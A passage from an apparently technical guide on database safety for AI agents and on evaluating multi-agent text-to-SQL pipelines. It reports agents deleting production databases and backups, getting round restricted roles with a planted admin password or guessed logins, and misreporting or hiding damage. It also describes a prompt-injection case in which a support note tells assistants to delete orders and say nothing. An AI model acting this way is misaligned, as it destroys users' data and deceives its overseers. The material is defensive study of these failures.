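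The agent deleted the data through Railway's infrastructure API without sending a DROP or DELETE statement to the database, so database roles and constraints couldn't have stopped it. Crane blamed three other safeguards.

The first was the prompt. Crane says the agent violated both Cursor's standing instructions and the project's own rules. The rule the agent later quoted was about destructive commands in Git, a version-control program, so it may not have explicitly covered storage volumes. The agent's written "confession" is weak evidence of why it acted, because the model wrote it only when Crane asked for an explanation.

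The second was the token. Crane complained that Railway's tokens had unlimited rights. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the interface didn't make the choice clear. A token limited to the staging environment would probably have prevented the deletion.

The third was the deletion process. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the API carried them out immediately.

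PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. By 27 April, Railway had recovered the missing data. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps off-site backups for disasters, even for customers who haven't set up their own. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API.

Fortune (2025) reported an earlier case in which an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes, then wrongly told its user that a rollback would not work.

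### Twenty-two scripted mistakes

Incidents like these don't show whether the model, its permissions or the database contributed most to the damage. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tried to separate these causes. They built an artificial shop with production and staging data and marked every fiftieth production record as protected. They compared the database before and after each test to check for missing or altered protected records, so the result didn't depend on what the agent reported.

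The first part of the study used no model. A script made 22 mistakes, such as dropping a table, deleting too many rows or running a staging cleanup on production. It tried each one on four relational databases: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. One mistake, a delayed deletion, didn't apply to any of the four.

Without preparation, almost every mistake that destroyed protected data did so permanently on all four systems. The systems differed only when the script dropped a table inside a transaction and then rolled the transaction back. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB did not, because they commit automatically before dropping a table.

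The researchers then repeated the mistakes with the minimum backup that each system's documentation describes. For PostgreSQL and the two MySQL-type systems, this includes a log of later changes.

Without a backup, 17 of the 21 mistakes tested on PostgreSQL caused permanent loss of protected data, as did 18 of 21 each on MySQL and MariaDB and 15 of 17 on SQLite. The researchers could undo all of these losses when they had the backup.

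This confirms that the documented procedures work under easy conditions, since the researchers made each backup just before the mistake, with no legitimate changes in between. SQLite's backup was a plain copy of the file, so in normal use a restore would lose everything written since the copy. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the data did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created, so operators of those systems need to check accounts separately after an incident.

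### What live agents destroyed

In the second part, agents worked on the same shop in nine data systems. These included three of the relational databases, the analytics database ClickHouse, the document database MongoDB and the message log Kafka. The main results come from four open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Each model attempted 12 tasks in three wordings, three times per wording, which gives 432 trials across the four models for each system and permission setting.

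Four of the tasks were ordinary reads and small changes. The others contained a hazard not stated in the prompt. In one, the agent was told that the disk was 95% full and asked to free space. In another, it was given a list of the tables the application used and told to remove anything else, but the list left out a backup copy of the orders table. The researchers made no backups of their own for these trials, so they counted a loss as permanent if the system's default features couldn't undo it.

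The table gives the percentage of trials with a permanent loss. "Default" is the account from the system's quick-start guide, usually an administrator account. "Restricted" is an account that can read and change data but, on most systems, can't drop or empty whole tables. The last two columns leave out trials in which the agent destroyed only the backup copy.

| System | Any loss, default | Any loss, restricted | Original records, default | Original records, restricted |
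|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| ClickHouse | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| MongoDB | 6.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| OpenSearch | 10.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Kafka | 11.3 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Valkey | 13.2 | 0.2 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| MySQL | 15.3 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| SQLite | 15.5 | no accounts | 6.3 | no accounts |

Agents working on Cassandra destroyed protected data in 62 of the 432 default trials, but the researchers could undo every loss because Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes, which reduced the number of trials with lost data from 68 to 17. The researchers added this recovery test after seeing the first results. They ran it seconds after each mistake, whereas an operator who noticed a dropped ClickHouse table an hour later would have been too late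 to restore it.

Of the 392 losses with default accounts, 215 affected only the backup copy. In most of those trials, the agent had followed the instruction to remove everything not on the list. In the rest, it had deleted the copy to free disk space. A backup in the same database under the same account is therefore one of the first things an agent may remove.

The layout of the data mattered a great deal on Valkey, a key-value store. The test put production data in database 0, where every new connection starts, and staging data in database 1. Agents asked to clean or reset staging often forgot to switch databases and emptied production, or used a command that empties every database. These two tasks caused 42 permanent losses, all on Valkey. On the SQL systems, connections didn't open inside the production data, so forgetting to switch would have made the command fail.

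The task with the failing revenue report tested whether agents would delete records to fix it. Agents with default accounts permanently destroyed or altered protected records in 12 of 323 trials. Across both permission settings, agents also deleted other production orders in 19 of 612 trials, but the main measure didn't count these deletions.

### What restricted rights changed

Restricted accounts prevented damage only when they lacked permission for the operation that caused it. Nearly all of Valkey's losses came from commands that empty a database, which the restricted account couldn't run. On PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, the account could still delete or change individual records, so losses of original records hardly changed. After PostgreSQL or MySQL rejected a command to empty or drop a table, some agents deleted its rows instead. In the disk-space task, this happened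 in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

With restricted accounts, success on the ordinary tasks fell by at most nine percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, however, the models completed so few ordinary tasks even with full rights that the test couldn't have detected a drop. The restricted accounts also blocked legitimate schema changes, as intended.

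After being refused, agents sometimes tried to log in to a different account. The researchers had left an administrator's password in one of the application's tables. It appeared in an agent's input in 106 of the 4,032 trials with restricted rights, and the agent used it in 24 of them. In 18 of those, the user had asked for a schema change that the agent's own account couldn't make. In a task designed to test this behaviour, no agent found the password, but in 127 of 288 trials the agent tried and failed to log in under guessed names such as "admin" or "root".

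Agents were also unreliable at reporting what they had done. Of 739 trials with damage, 123 ended with no report, nearly always because the agent had used all its turns. The scoring program flagged 49 reports for missing or denying the damage, but the researchers read them and found that 23 were accurate. At least 149 trials (20%) therefore lacked an accurate report, and the number may be higher because nobody reread the reports that the program had passed. An operator should check the database's logs and compare the database with an earlier state to find out what changed.

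### How far the damage study can be trusted

The models were small by current standards, and Kaya and colleagues tested no frontier model or commercial agent, so the loss rates are weak evidence of how often a current product would make such mistakes. The PocketOS agent ran one of the strongest models of its time, so capability alone doesn't prevent these mistakes. In a smaller comparison, Qwen models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters all had loss rates between 11% and 13%. The findings about what each database can undo are more general because they don't depend on the model.

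Repeating trials also added little evidence, because the repeats nearly always ended the same way, and each system had only 36 distinct combinations of task and wording. With default accounts, loss rates ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across the four main models and from 0% to 15.5% across the nine systems. The study can't settle whether the model or the database matters more.

The researchers registered seven hypotheses in advance, and four failed. They had expected the scripted mistakes to have different permanent effects on different databases, but only one in 21 did. They had also expected restricted agents to use the planted password in the task built for it, agents to obey hidden instructions equally often on every system, and at least a quarter of damaging trials to lack an accurate report. Two of the three successes, on restricted rights and backups, followed largely from how the researchers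 had set up the tests. The third, that attempted damage would vary more between systems than between models, became inconclusive on the hazardous tasks when the researchers corrected the measure to include more kinds of write.

The developers of LibreDB Studio, a database tool, ran the study and funded it themselves. They did not include their tool in the comparison, and they published their code and trial records so others can check the results. But no independent person validated the scoring program, which missed some kinds of damage.

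### Text in rows that an agent obeys

A language model receives its instructions and the data it reads as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Anyone who can write to the database, for instance through a product review or a support message, can therefore try to give the agent instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Kaya and colleagues tested a case in which the user asked for a summary of recent support notes, and one note told automated assistants to delete all cancelled orders and not mention it. On the four SQL systems, agents that read the note obeyed it 35% to 48% of the time. Restricted accounts didn't help, because they allowed row deletions. On several other systems, the agents rarely managed to read the note.

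Warnings in the prompt and programs that scan for suspicious text can reduce the risk, but an attacker may get past them by rewording the instruction. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They describe several designs that follow this principle, all of which give up some flexibility.

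The strictest design lets the model choose only from a fixed list of actions, such as prepared queries with blanks to fill in, and never shows it the results. Instructions hidden in the results therefore can't reach the model, but users can ask only the questions the builder anticipated.

A second design fixes the sequence of actions before the agent reads any rows. Text in the database can then distort the answer, but it can't add a deletion to the plan. However, the agent can't change the plan when it sees an unexpected result, so this design wouldn't work for OpenAI's in-house data agent, which investigates suspicious intermediate results.

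A third design uses one model to plan and call tools without seeing the rows, and another to read the rows without access to tools. Ordinary code restricts what the second model can pass back, for example to a number or to "yes" or "no". In a text-to-SQL pipeline, the model that writes the answer can read the result without having access to the database. An SQL checker that inspects results can still request a retry if it returns only a fixed code such as "empty" or "wrong unit", though this helps the generator less than a written explanation would. An instruction hidden in the data can still cause the checker to return the wrong code, but it can't dictate the SQL.

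Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a version of an SQL agent in which generated code processes the query results without passing them to a model. This keeps database text away from the model, but the agent can no longer check whether the data are enough to answer the question. The code also needs to run in an isolated environment, because the user's own request can contain an attack.

User approval works better for a few rare actions, such as deleting a table, than for everything an agent does. If the user must approve each step, the number of requests grows with every query, and tired users approve things they shouldn't.

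### Rules about where data may flow

Another option is to stop untrusted text before it leaves the database. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) describes FlowGuard, a prototype for rules about how data move through a query. Ordinary access rules depend on who is asking and which tables they want, but FlowGuard rules can also depend on which stored rows contributed to each row of the result.

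One such rule marks every new piece of text as unchecked and removes any result row that draws on unchecked data. This would have kept the planted support note from the agent, but it would also have hidden every genuine note that nobody had checked yet. An agent asked to summarise the latest notes might then have found none. The rule also fails if a checking program approves a malicious note.

FlowGuard can restrict changes too. For example, it can allow a user's status to change from "created" to "verified" and block every other change. It can't yet handle processes that return to an earlier state, such as closing and then reopening a support ticket.

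The FlowGuard prototype enforces its rules by rewriting each query before it runs. In an early test with one simple rule on a subset of standard benchmark queries, this added almost no time to most of them. More complicated rules may add more time. FlowGuard stops tracking data once they leave the database, so it can't control what an agent does with a result in a later step or another tool.

### Leaks through permitted queries

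Requests that only read data can still do harm if they return records the user isn't allowed to see. Many agents connect through one service account for all users, and that account can often read more than most of those users may. Because every query comes from the same account, the database can't apply the limits of the person asking. Wang and colleagues list this among eight types of weakness in data agents. They tested four open-source and two commercial systems, and each had at least five of the eight.

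Telling the model what each user may see is a weak defence, partly because a long session can push those instructions out of the model's attention. Running each request with the user's own rights is better, because the database then refuses or filters out whatever that user isn't allowed to read. This takes work to set up and maintain. Two people may also get different answers to the same question, so the answer should state which records it covers. Some legitimate questions become impossible to answer. For example, a regional manager with access to only one region can't compare it with the national average unless the builder provides that average separately.

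Per-user rights don't prevent a user from combining answers. A user who may see only totals can ask for a group's total and then for the same total without one person. Each query is harmless alone, but subtracting the second total from the first gives that person's value.

A common precaution is to hide results based on too few people. Summers and colleagues give a rule that removes result rows with fewer than three contributors when the question comes from a member of the public. In the shop's table, this rule would remove every row from a count of orders by status, because the cancelled order comes from one customer and the completed orders from two. With more data the loss would be smaller, but an answer writer without information about the rule could present a shortened result as complete.

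Even this rule doesn't stop the subtraction, because both totals can cover large groups. To prevent it, the system must either limit how many overlapping queries a user may run or add random noise to the answers. Adding noise is called differential privacy when it provides a formal privacy guarantee. Query limits interrupt honest analysts and noise hides exact figures, so a company should apply these measures to sensitive columns, not to ordinary sales counts.

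### Which safeguards an agent can override

The table ranks five safeguards from the easiest for an agent to override to the hardest.

| Safeguard | How an agent can get past it | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | By ignoring or misreading it | Any action the agent has the rights to take |
| Keyword filter | By writing the statement another way | Harmful statements that match no pattern |
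| Database role | By using another account | Harmful statements that the role allows |
| Constraint | By removing it, if the account may change the table | Wrong values that satisfy the rule |
| Backup outside the agent's reach | Not through the agent's own access | Downtime, leaks and the loss of changes since the backup |

Agents often obey instructions not to change data. When Kaya and colleagues announced a freeze on changes and asked only for a count, no agent with a default account permanently destroyed protected data in 324 trials. But that task gave the agents little reason to change anything, whereas the PocketOS agent had met an obstacle.

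The ranking doesn't measure how many mistakes each safeguard catches. On the three systems with user accounts, the scripted mistakes caused permanent loss in 53 combinations of mistake and database. The restricted role prevented 29 of these, the stronger of two keyword filters prevented 38, and the two together prevented 41. The filter blocked updates without a WHERE clause, which the role allowed, but didn't recognise a destructive change to a column's type, which the role blocked. Neither stopped a cleanup meant for staging from running on production.

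The filter's score is probably too high, because the same people wrote the filter and the mistakes it was tested on in the same week. The filter also caught none of the statements written to evade it. A filter is therefore useful alongside a restricted role, but not in place of one.

The database role in that study could still write to the database. A pipeline that only answers questions should have a stricter role that can read only the tables and columns it needs. Accepting only statements that begin with SELECT doesn't give the same protection, because in PostgreSQL a SELECT can call a function that changes data. With a read-only role, the database would normally refuse that change.

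If the agent does need to write, its role should cover only the tables it needs and should not allow it to alter their structure, since an agent that can do that can also remove their constraints. The agent should not be able to read the password for any more powerful account.

The backup needs separate storage and credentials, and someone other than the agent should practise restoring it. How often to back up depends on how much recent work the company can tolerate losing. PocketOS had a backup it could restore at once, but that backup was three months old.

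## How errors pass from one agent to the next

Suppose a builder tests three agents separately on valid questions. The validator accepts 92% of them, the rewriter preserves the meaning of 95%, and the generator writes the right SQL for 90%. If their failures are independent and no later agent repairs an earlier mistake, the share of valid questions with the right result is

0.92 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.787

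or about 79%. Each agent looks reliable alone, but the pipeline fails on about one question in five. Ten stages that each succeed 95% of the time would give only 60%.

Neither assumption holds in practice. Later agents repair some errors. If the generator also sees the original question, it may write the right SQL for, say, 40% of the questions that were badly rewritten. The result is then 0.92 × (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.40), or 80.5%. A checking step can raise this further if it fixes more queries than it breaks.

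No later agent can recover the 8% of questions that the validator rejected, because the pipeline never writes SQL for them. Even with a perfect rewriter, generator and checker, this pipeline can't answer more than 92% of the questions.

Failures also aren't independent. In a chain without repairs, more questions succeed when the agents fail on the same ones. If the three agents' failures overlapped as much as possible, 90% of questions would succeed, and if they never overlapped, only 77% would. Shared mistakes are harmful when one agent is supposed to check another. Suppose a generator gets 10 queries in 100 wrong and a checker normally catches 80% of wrong queries, leaving two. If the checker runs on the same model and shares the misreading behind five of the ten, it misses those five and catches four of the other five, leaving six.

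Discussion between agents can make shared mistakes more common. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate their answers to 250 multiple-choice questions over three rounds. All five copies ended with the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five answers drawn independently. A later step that treats agreement as a sign of confidence would therefore have accepted many more wrong answers after the debate. In the paper's simple model of debate, another round lowers accuracy once the agents are right more often than r / (r + h), the same limit as for a checking step.

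The evidence that using different models helps is mixed. Combining judge models from two companies helped in Richardson's SQL experiments. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi mixed Llama with a small Qwen model, the models' mistakes overlapped less, but the accuracy of their combined vote rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

### Two versions of the Chicago pipeline

Rao and colleagues built two versions of their Chicago crime pipeline to test whether extra components improve answers. The simple version fetches the schema, writes a query, runs it and writes the answer. The full version adds the keyword validator at the start and the EXPLAIN check, with up to two retries, before the query runs. Both use the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

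The researchers gave the SQL-writing step four prompts. The first was a single sentence. The second explained how the tables are linked and gave ten rules for writing queries. The third added one worked example to those rules, and the fourth added four. Each version ran five times with each prompt on the same 96 questions, which gave 3,840 responses. A result counted as right if it matched the reference or a Claude model judged it equivalent. The table gives averages over the five runs, as percentages of all 96 questions.

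| Prompt | Simple: query ran | Simple: right result | Full: query ran | Full: right result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 67.1 | 62.1 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Rules | 99.0 | 93.1 | 91.7 | 86.2 |
| Rules and one example | 98.5 | 91.9 | 91.7 | 86.7 |
| Rules and four examples | 97.9 | 91.5 | 91.7 | 87.5 |

With the one-sentence prompt, a third of the simple pipeline's queries failed, mainly because the columns have upper-case names, which PostgreSQL recognises only inside double quotes. The full pipeline's model made the same mistake about as often, but retries corrected it. Of 440 queries, 146 failed the first check, and all 146 passed on a later attempt.

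One of the ten rules told the model to add the quotes, and these failures almost disappeared. Across the three better prompts, only 14 of the full pipeline's 1,320 queries failed the first check, and retries fixed those too. In total, the loop got all 160 failed queries to run, but the study doesn't record how many returned the right result.

The validator rejected the same eight valid questions in all 20 runs of the full pipeline. Seven of them, such as "Which year had the highest number of homicide offenses?", used "Which..." or "What is the...". Neither phrase was on the list of accepted phrases, although "what are the" was. The eighth, "List all distinct location risk categories", contained none of the required data words. Losing these eight of the 96 questions limited the full pipeline to 91.7%, however good the prompt was.

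With the rules prompt, the simple pipeline failed on an average of 6.6 questions per run, of which one was a query that didn't execute and 5.6 were wrong results. The full pipeline failed on an average of 13.2, of which eight were rejections and 5.2 were wrong results. With any of the three better prompts, at most two of the simple pipeline's queries per run failed to execute, so there were few for retries to fix.

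The study can't isolate the effect of the validator or the retries because no version had one without the other. The validator may therefore not account for the whole gap, although it appears to from these counts. The published totals also don't show how the simple pipeline did on the eight rejected questions. If it answered all eight correctly, it scored 91.5% on the other 88, and if it missed nearly all of them, it scored close to 100%. The full pipeline scored 94.7% on those 88, so the retries may have come with better or worse results.

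All the simple pipeline's runs came first, so the suspected change at the model provider, which might explain the miscopied numbers, could also have affected the SQL.

The test also contained no out-of-scope questions, so the validator could only lower the score. Nobody audited the model judge, although the same version also came out ahead with every prompt when only exact matches were counted.

### What a hand-off loses

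A hand-off can't add information about the answer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) bases its case on this principle, known as the data processing inequality. If Y is the answer the user needs, Q the question and W a rewrite made from the question alone, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(Y; Q)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A generator that receives only W can't recover a lost detail except by guessing. The rewrite can still be useful, because a model may find clear wording easier to work with.

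Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, measured how much information is lost when an agent writes up what it has learned. Fifteen models interviewed a simulated customer about the requirements for a text-to-SQL system, then wrote a requirements document for the next agent. Across 450 conversations, the documents omitted or misstated 874 (21%) of the 4,122 facts the customer disclosed. One document captured 82% of the requirements it should have included but left out the response-time limits the finished system had to meet.

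The 21% figure is approximate because a model judge labelled the facts. On a sample of 51, a human reviewer agreed with 82% of its labels for what the customer had disclosed and 71% of its labels for what the document contained.

A fixed format might reduce such losses. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested chains in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor sees that proposal and works on the question, and a critic reviews the result. In the simple version, each agent passed on the question and a one-letter answer. The "accountable" version gave the agents defined roles, checked the format of each output and recorded every answer. On 127 multiple-choice programming questions, accuracy for three Claude Sonnet agents rose from 61% to 98%.

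The better hand-off probably explains little of that gain. The Claude planner, which comes first and receives no hand-off, was right about 96% of the time, while Claude as a single agent scored 54%, so the planner's instructions or answer format must have made much of the difference. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, three accountable agents scored 93.5% on a set of exam questions, compared with 92.4% for a single agent. Accountable chains cost about two to three times as much as single models.

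The recorded answers also show that later agents can correct many of the planner's errors. Two accountable chains with GPT-4o as the planner each answered the 263 exam questions. The planner was wrong in 213 of the 526 cases, but the final accuracies imply that the chains gave only 84 wrong answers, so later agents corrected at least 129 of the planner's errors. In one of the two chains, the later agents were stronger models than the planner.

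Barrak concludes that most of the remaining failures began with the planner. Barrak compared each agent's answer with the known one and attributed each failure to the earliest agent whose mistake survived to the end. This rule assigns the failure to the planner whenever all three agents are wrong, even if the question was too hard for any of them. The result shows where errors first appeared, but a better planner would not necessarily have prevented them.

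### Weak and strong agents together

*BAPPA* (Ahmed, Ahasan and colleagues, 2025) tested three multi-agent designs on 500 BIRD questions, using open models of different sizes. In the first design, three copies of a model with different personas discuss their queries for three rounds, and a judge combines the queries. In the second, a reasoning model writes a plan and another model turns it into SQL. In the third, several models write queries and a reasoning model produces the final query from them.

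The table shows execution accuracy for the first two designs. The two planners are a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, which scored 15.4% when it wrote the SQL itself, and QwQ-32B, which scored 47.6%.

| Model writing the SQL | Alone | After discussion | Plans from R1-7B | Plans from QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.2 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 43.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.2 | 39.6 | 25.6 | 45.2 |
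| Qwen 2.5 32B | 43.8 | 23.6 | 42.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B | 49.6 | 39.0 | 28.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 49.4 | 48.4 | 34.2 | 35.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.4 | 52.6 | 46.4 | 56.0 |

The weak planner lowered every score in the table, by more than 20 points for one of the coding models. These models could have written better SQL by ignoring the plan, but they evidently followed it often enough to repeat its mistakes.

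The strong planner, QwQ-32B, helped the two smallest models most, but both still did worse with its plans than it did when it wrote the SQL itself. In those cases, leaving out the second agent would have worked better. Only Gemma 3 27B, using the plans, clearly beat both its own solo score and the planner's. The third design brought a similarly modest gain for the strongest models. QwQ-32B reached 54.4% working from the queries of three large models, the best of which scored 52.4% alone.

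Discussion helped the two small models but cut the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 32B almost in half. Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B gained 9.6 points between the first and second rounds of discussion, a result Ahmed and colleagues highlight, but it still finished below the 49.6% it had reached alone. The researchers report the best of several runs and did not equalise the amount of computation. All the models are old by late-2026 standards.

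### Giving the model fewer decisions

A pipeline can also limit the spread of errors by leaving less to the model. In *PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026), a single call to GPT-4o-mini chooses steps from a library of 25 and fills in their settings. The pipeline uses no model after this call. Ordinary code runs seven checks, such as whether each step produces the type of data the next one needs, and assembles a program from fixed templates.

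The test had 300 data-processing tasks, such as loading a file, storing it in a database and exporting a summary. A task counted as a success only if all three attempts worked. PlanCompiler failed 22 tasks, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which each wrote the whole program freely, failed 98 and 113. The model calls cost $0.36 in total for PlanCompiler, $2.14 for GPT-4.1 and $18.39 for Claude.

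PlanCompiler failed in two ways. In nine tasks, the model confused a database connection with a file or a table in its plan, and the type check stopped the plan before anything ran. In the other 13, the plan passed every check and the program ran, but the output lacked the required column name, "count", because the model had counted records in a free-form SQL query instead of using the library's counting step. The checks don't examine the text of a query, so, like an SQL syntax check, they can't catch this kind of error.

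Harikumar designed the benchmark around PlanCompiler's library of steps, so it favours PlanCompiler. The counting step always names its column "count", and about 45% of GPT-4.1's failures came from giving count columns other names. Claude succeeded on 45 of the 50 tasks that stored data in a database and read it back, and PlanCompiler succeeded on 42. PlanCompiler also can't perform a task that needs a step missing from its library. The approach is better suited to a company whose users ask the same few kinds of question than to one whose analysts ask anything.

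### One agent or several at equal cost

A system of five agents usually makes at least five model calls. If it outperforms one agent that makes a single call, the extra computation may explain the gain. The single agent could have used the same amount of computation to reason for longer, or to make five independent attempts and take a vote.

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed nine published studies. Among the comparisons that also included repeated sampling, the multi-agent systems beat a single model's one attempt in 123. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single model could take several samples. Against baselines that used sampling or a matched budget, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average. This average doesn't represent the whole literature, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits.

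In the paper's own experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, debate and voting did not clearly differ in score when they used about the same number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Debate scored 1.5 points lower, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points lower to 3.5 points higher. A design in which a model combines several agents' answers scored 7.2 points lower, and its interval excluded zero.

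Five agents that each saw part of the evidence reached 18% accuracy after debating, below the 25% expected from guessing. They rarely shared all the evidence they had with one another. A single agent with all the evidence reached 92.5% accuracy and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested a system closer to a database pipeline, which handled simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. An orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent made all the tool calls, and a policy advisor interpreted the company's rules. They compared this team with a single agent built on the same model, and limited how much text the team could generate in each conversation based on how much the single agent generated.

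The team's success rate was 28 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from 12 to 44 points. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and domain and tied in the other. The researchers also removed the limit in the two combinations where an earlier rule of thumb predicted that a team would help. The team at best tied in those combinations, while generating 5.5 times as much text. It also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, although such a reduction was the main reason to expect a benefit.

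Part of the problem was that the orchestrator gave orders without seeing the tool descriptions, which only the database agent had. About three quarters of its orders to change data were not executed exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not use it in the main experiment, so a better-designed team of agents might do less badly. The models were also mostly small.

For long tasks, however, there is strong evidence that coordinated agents can outperform a single agent. In *AgentRadio* (2026), four Claude Opus 4.6 agents that negotiated and stayed aware of one another's work solved 62.1% of tasks, at $19.45 per task. Running a single agent six times and keeping the best attempt solved 37.9%, at $17.76 per task. With a DeepSeek model, the gap was 19.4 percentage points. Agents that divided the work without this coordination did only about as well as the six single runs, though they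 cost less than a third as much. A typical database question is much shorter than these tasks, so there is less work to divide.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that separate agents make most sense when they differ, for instance in their permissions, their models or expertise that someone can verify independently. By that test, a model that reads database rows but has no access to the database should be a separate agent, because the separation limits what an attacker can do. A second copy of the generator that only reconsiders the first one's query does not meet the test, so measurements are needed to show that it helps.

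### Removing an agent or correcting its output

The simplest measurement is ablation, which means removing one agent and rerunning the same questions. For the two components Rao and colleagues added, a full ablation needs four versions: neither component, only the validator, only the retries, and both. The builder should alternate between versions instead of finishing one before starting the next, so that a change by the model provider affects them all. The test also needs some out-of-scope questions, because the validator can't improve the results without them.

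Testing every combination of five optional agents would take 32 versions of the pipeline, so builders usually remove one agent at a time. This can hide the value of agents that overlap. If two checkers catch the same error, it gets through only when both are removed. Builders should also test removing agents with similar jobs together.

Some agents, such as the generator, can't be removed, but a builder can correct an agent's output and replay the rest of the run. The program keeps the earlier agents' recorded outputs, replaces the chosen agent's output with a correct one, and runs the later agents again. If the final answer becomes right, the later agents could handle the request given the right input. MAC-SQL applies a similar test to a whole benchmark by replacing the Selector's output with the correct tables and columns.

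Models can give different answers to the same input, so a single replay proves little. The builder should replay each failed run several times with the correction and several times without it. If the answer is right in eight of ten replays with the correction and seven of ten without it, the correction made little difference. Correcting either the rewrite or the SQL may also be enough to produce the right answer, so replay alone doesn't always identify a single cause.

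### Planting a known error

Replay starts from failed runs, but a builder can also take a successful run and introduce a known error into one agent's output. The builder then lets the later agents continue and records whether they catch the error, ignore it or make it worse.

Take "How many customers ordered last month?" and suppose the shop counts cancelled orders, so the right result is 2. In a successful run, the rewriter produced "How many different customers placed an order in November 2026, including cancelled orders?" The builder replaces this with "How many orders did the shop receive in November 2026?" The generator then writes a query that counts rows, and the database returns 3. The SQL is valid, so it passes the syntax check and the dry run. From here there are three possible outcomes:

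- **Caught:** a checker compares the SQL with the user's original question and sends it back. The generator counts distinct customers, and the user receives the right answer, 2.
- **Ignored:** no agent reacts, and the answer is "Three customers ordered last month."
- **Enlarged:** the answer writer knows that the shop has three customers and writes "All of our customers ordered last month." The wrong count has become a false statement about Cara, who ordered only in December.

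The builder repeats this on 100 requests that the pipeline normally answers correctly, using the same kind of error each time. The table gives invented results for two versions of the pipeline.

| What the later agents receive | Caught | Ignored | Enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rewrite | 5 | 85 | 10 |
| The rewrite and the original question | 70 | 26 | 4 |

If the rewriter makes this kind of mistake in 5% of real requests, it causes wrong answers in about 4.8% of requests in the first version and 1.5% in the second. Unlike the chain calculation, these figures account for errors that get repaired. The builder should also run the 100 requests without a planted error, to count how many right answers each version spoils.

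The planted errors should resemble mistakes from real traces, because a checker will catch an absurd rewrite more easily than a plausible one. Irrelevant text can instead test whether agents use a message at all. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the debaters' messages with messages about unrelated questions, it made little difference to accuracy on the multiple-choice test, which was 55.0%, compared with 56.7% for the real debate.

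Some planted errors should be choices that an agent makes without telling the user, such as changing "including cancelled orders" to "that they did not cancel". If nearly all of these errors reach the user, adding another checker at the end won't help. The pipeline needs to flag the choice before it writes the SQL.

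## Scoring the pipeline's answers

A builder who removes an agent or deliberately adds an error to test the pipeline still needs a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Builders usually run a reference query and compare its result with the pipeline's. The score can be wrong because of the comparison, the reference query or the data both queries run on.

### Comparing two results

Two correct queries can return results that look different, so the scoring program needs rules about which differences to ignore. The table lists the main decisions, with examples based on the shop's four orders.

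| Decision | Question | Results to compare | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row order | List November's orders, newest first | The same rows in two orders | Check the order only if the question asks for one |
| Repeated rows | Which customers ordered in November? | Ana, Ana, Ben / Ana, Ben | Decide for each question whether repeats matter |
| Extra columns | Which customers ordered in November? | Names / names and order counts | Accept extras if the requested columns are right |
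| Ties | Who has placed the fewest orders? | Ben / Ben and Cara | Require all tied rows unless the question asks for one |
| Rounding | What share of November's orders were completed? | 0.67 / 0.6667 / 66.7% | Fix the unit and the number of decimals |
| Empty results | Who ordered in October? | Two empty tables | Test again on data with October orders |

Benchmarks handle these points differently. BIRD compares results as sets of rows (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, *SpotIt*, 2025), so it ignores row order and repeated rows. A query that sorts the shop's orders the wrong way round would pass. Since July 2023, BIRD has accepted queries that return all tied rows as well as queries that return only one, according to its website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. In *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), Lee, Chay and colleagues instead tell agents in advance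 to return all ties and round to four decimals. Their scoring program checks at most 100 rows, so it can miss errors beyond that point.

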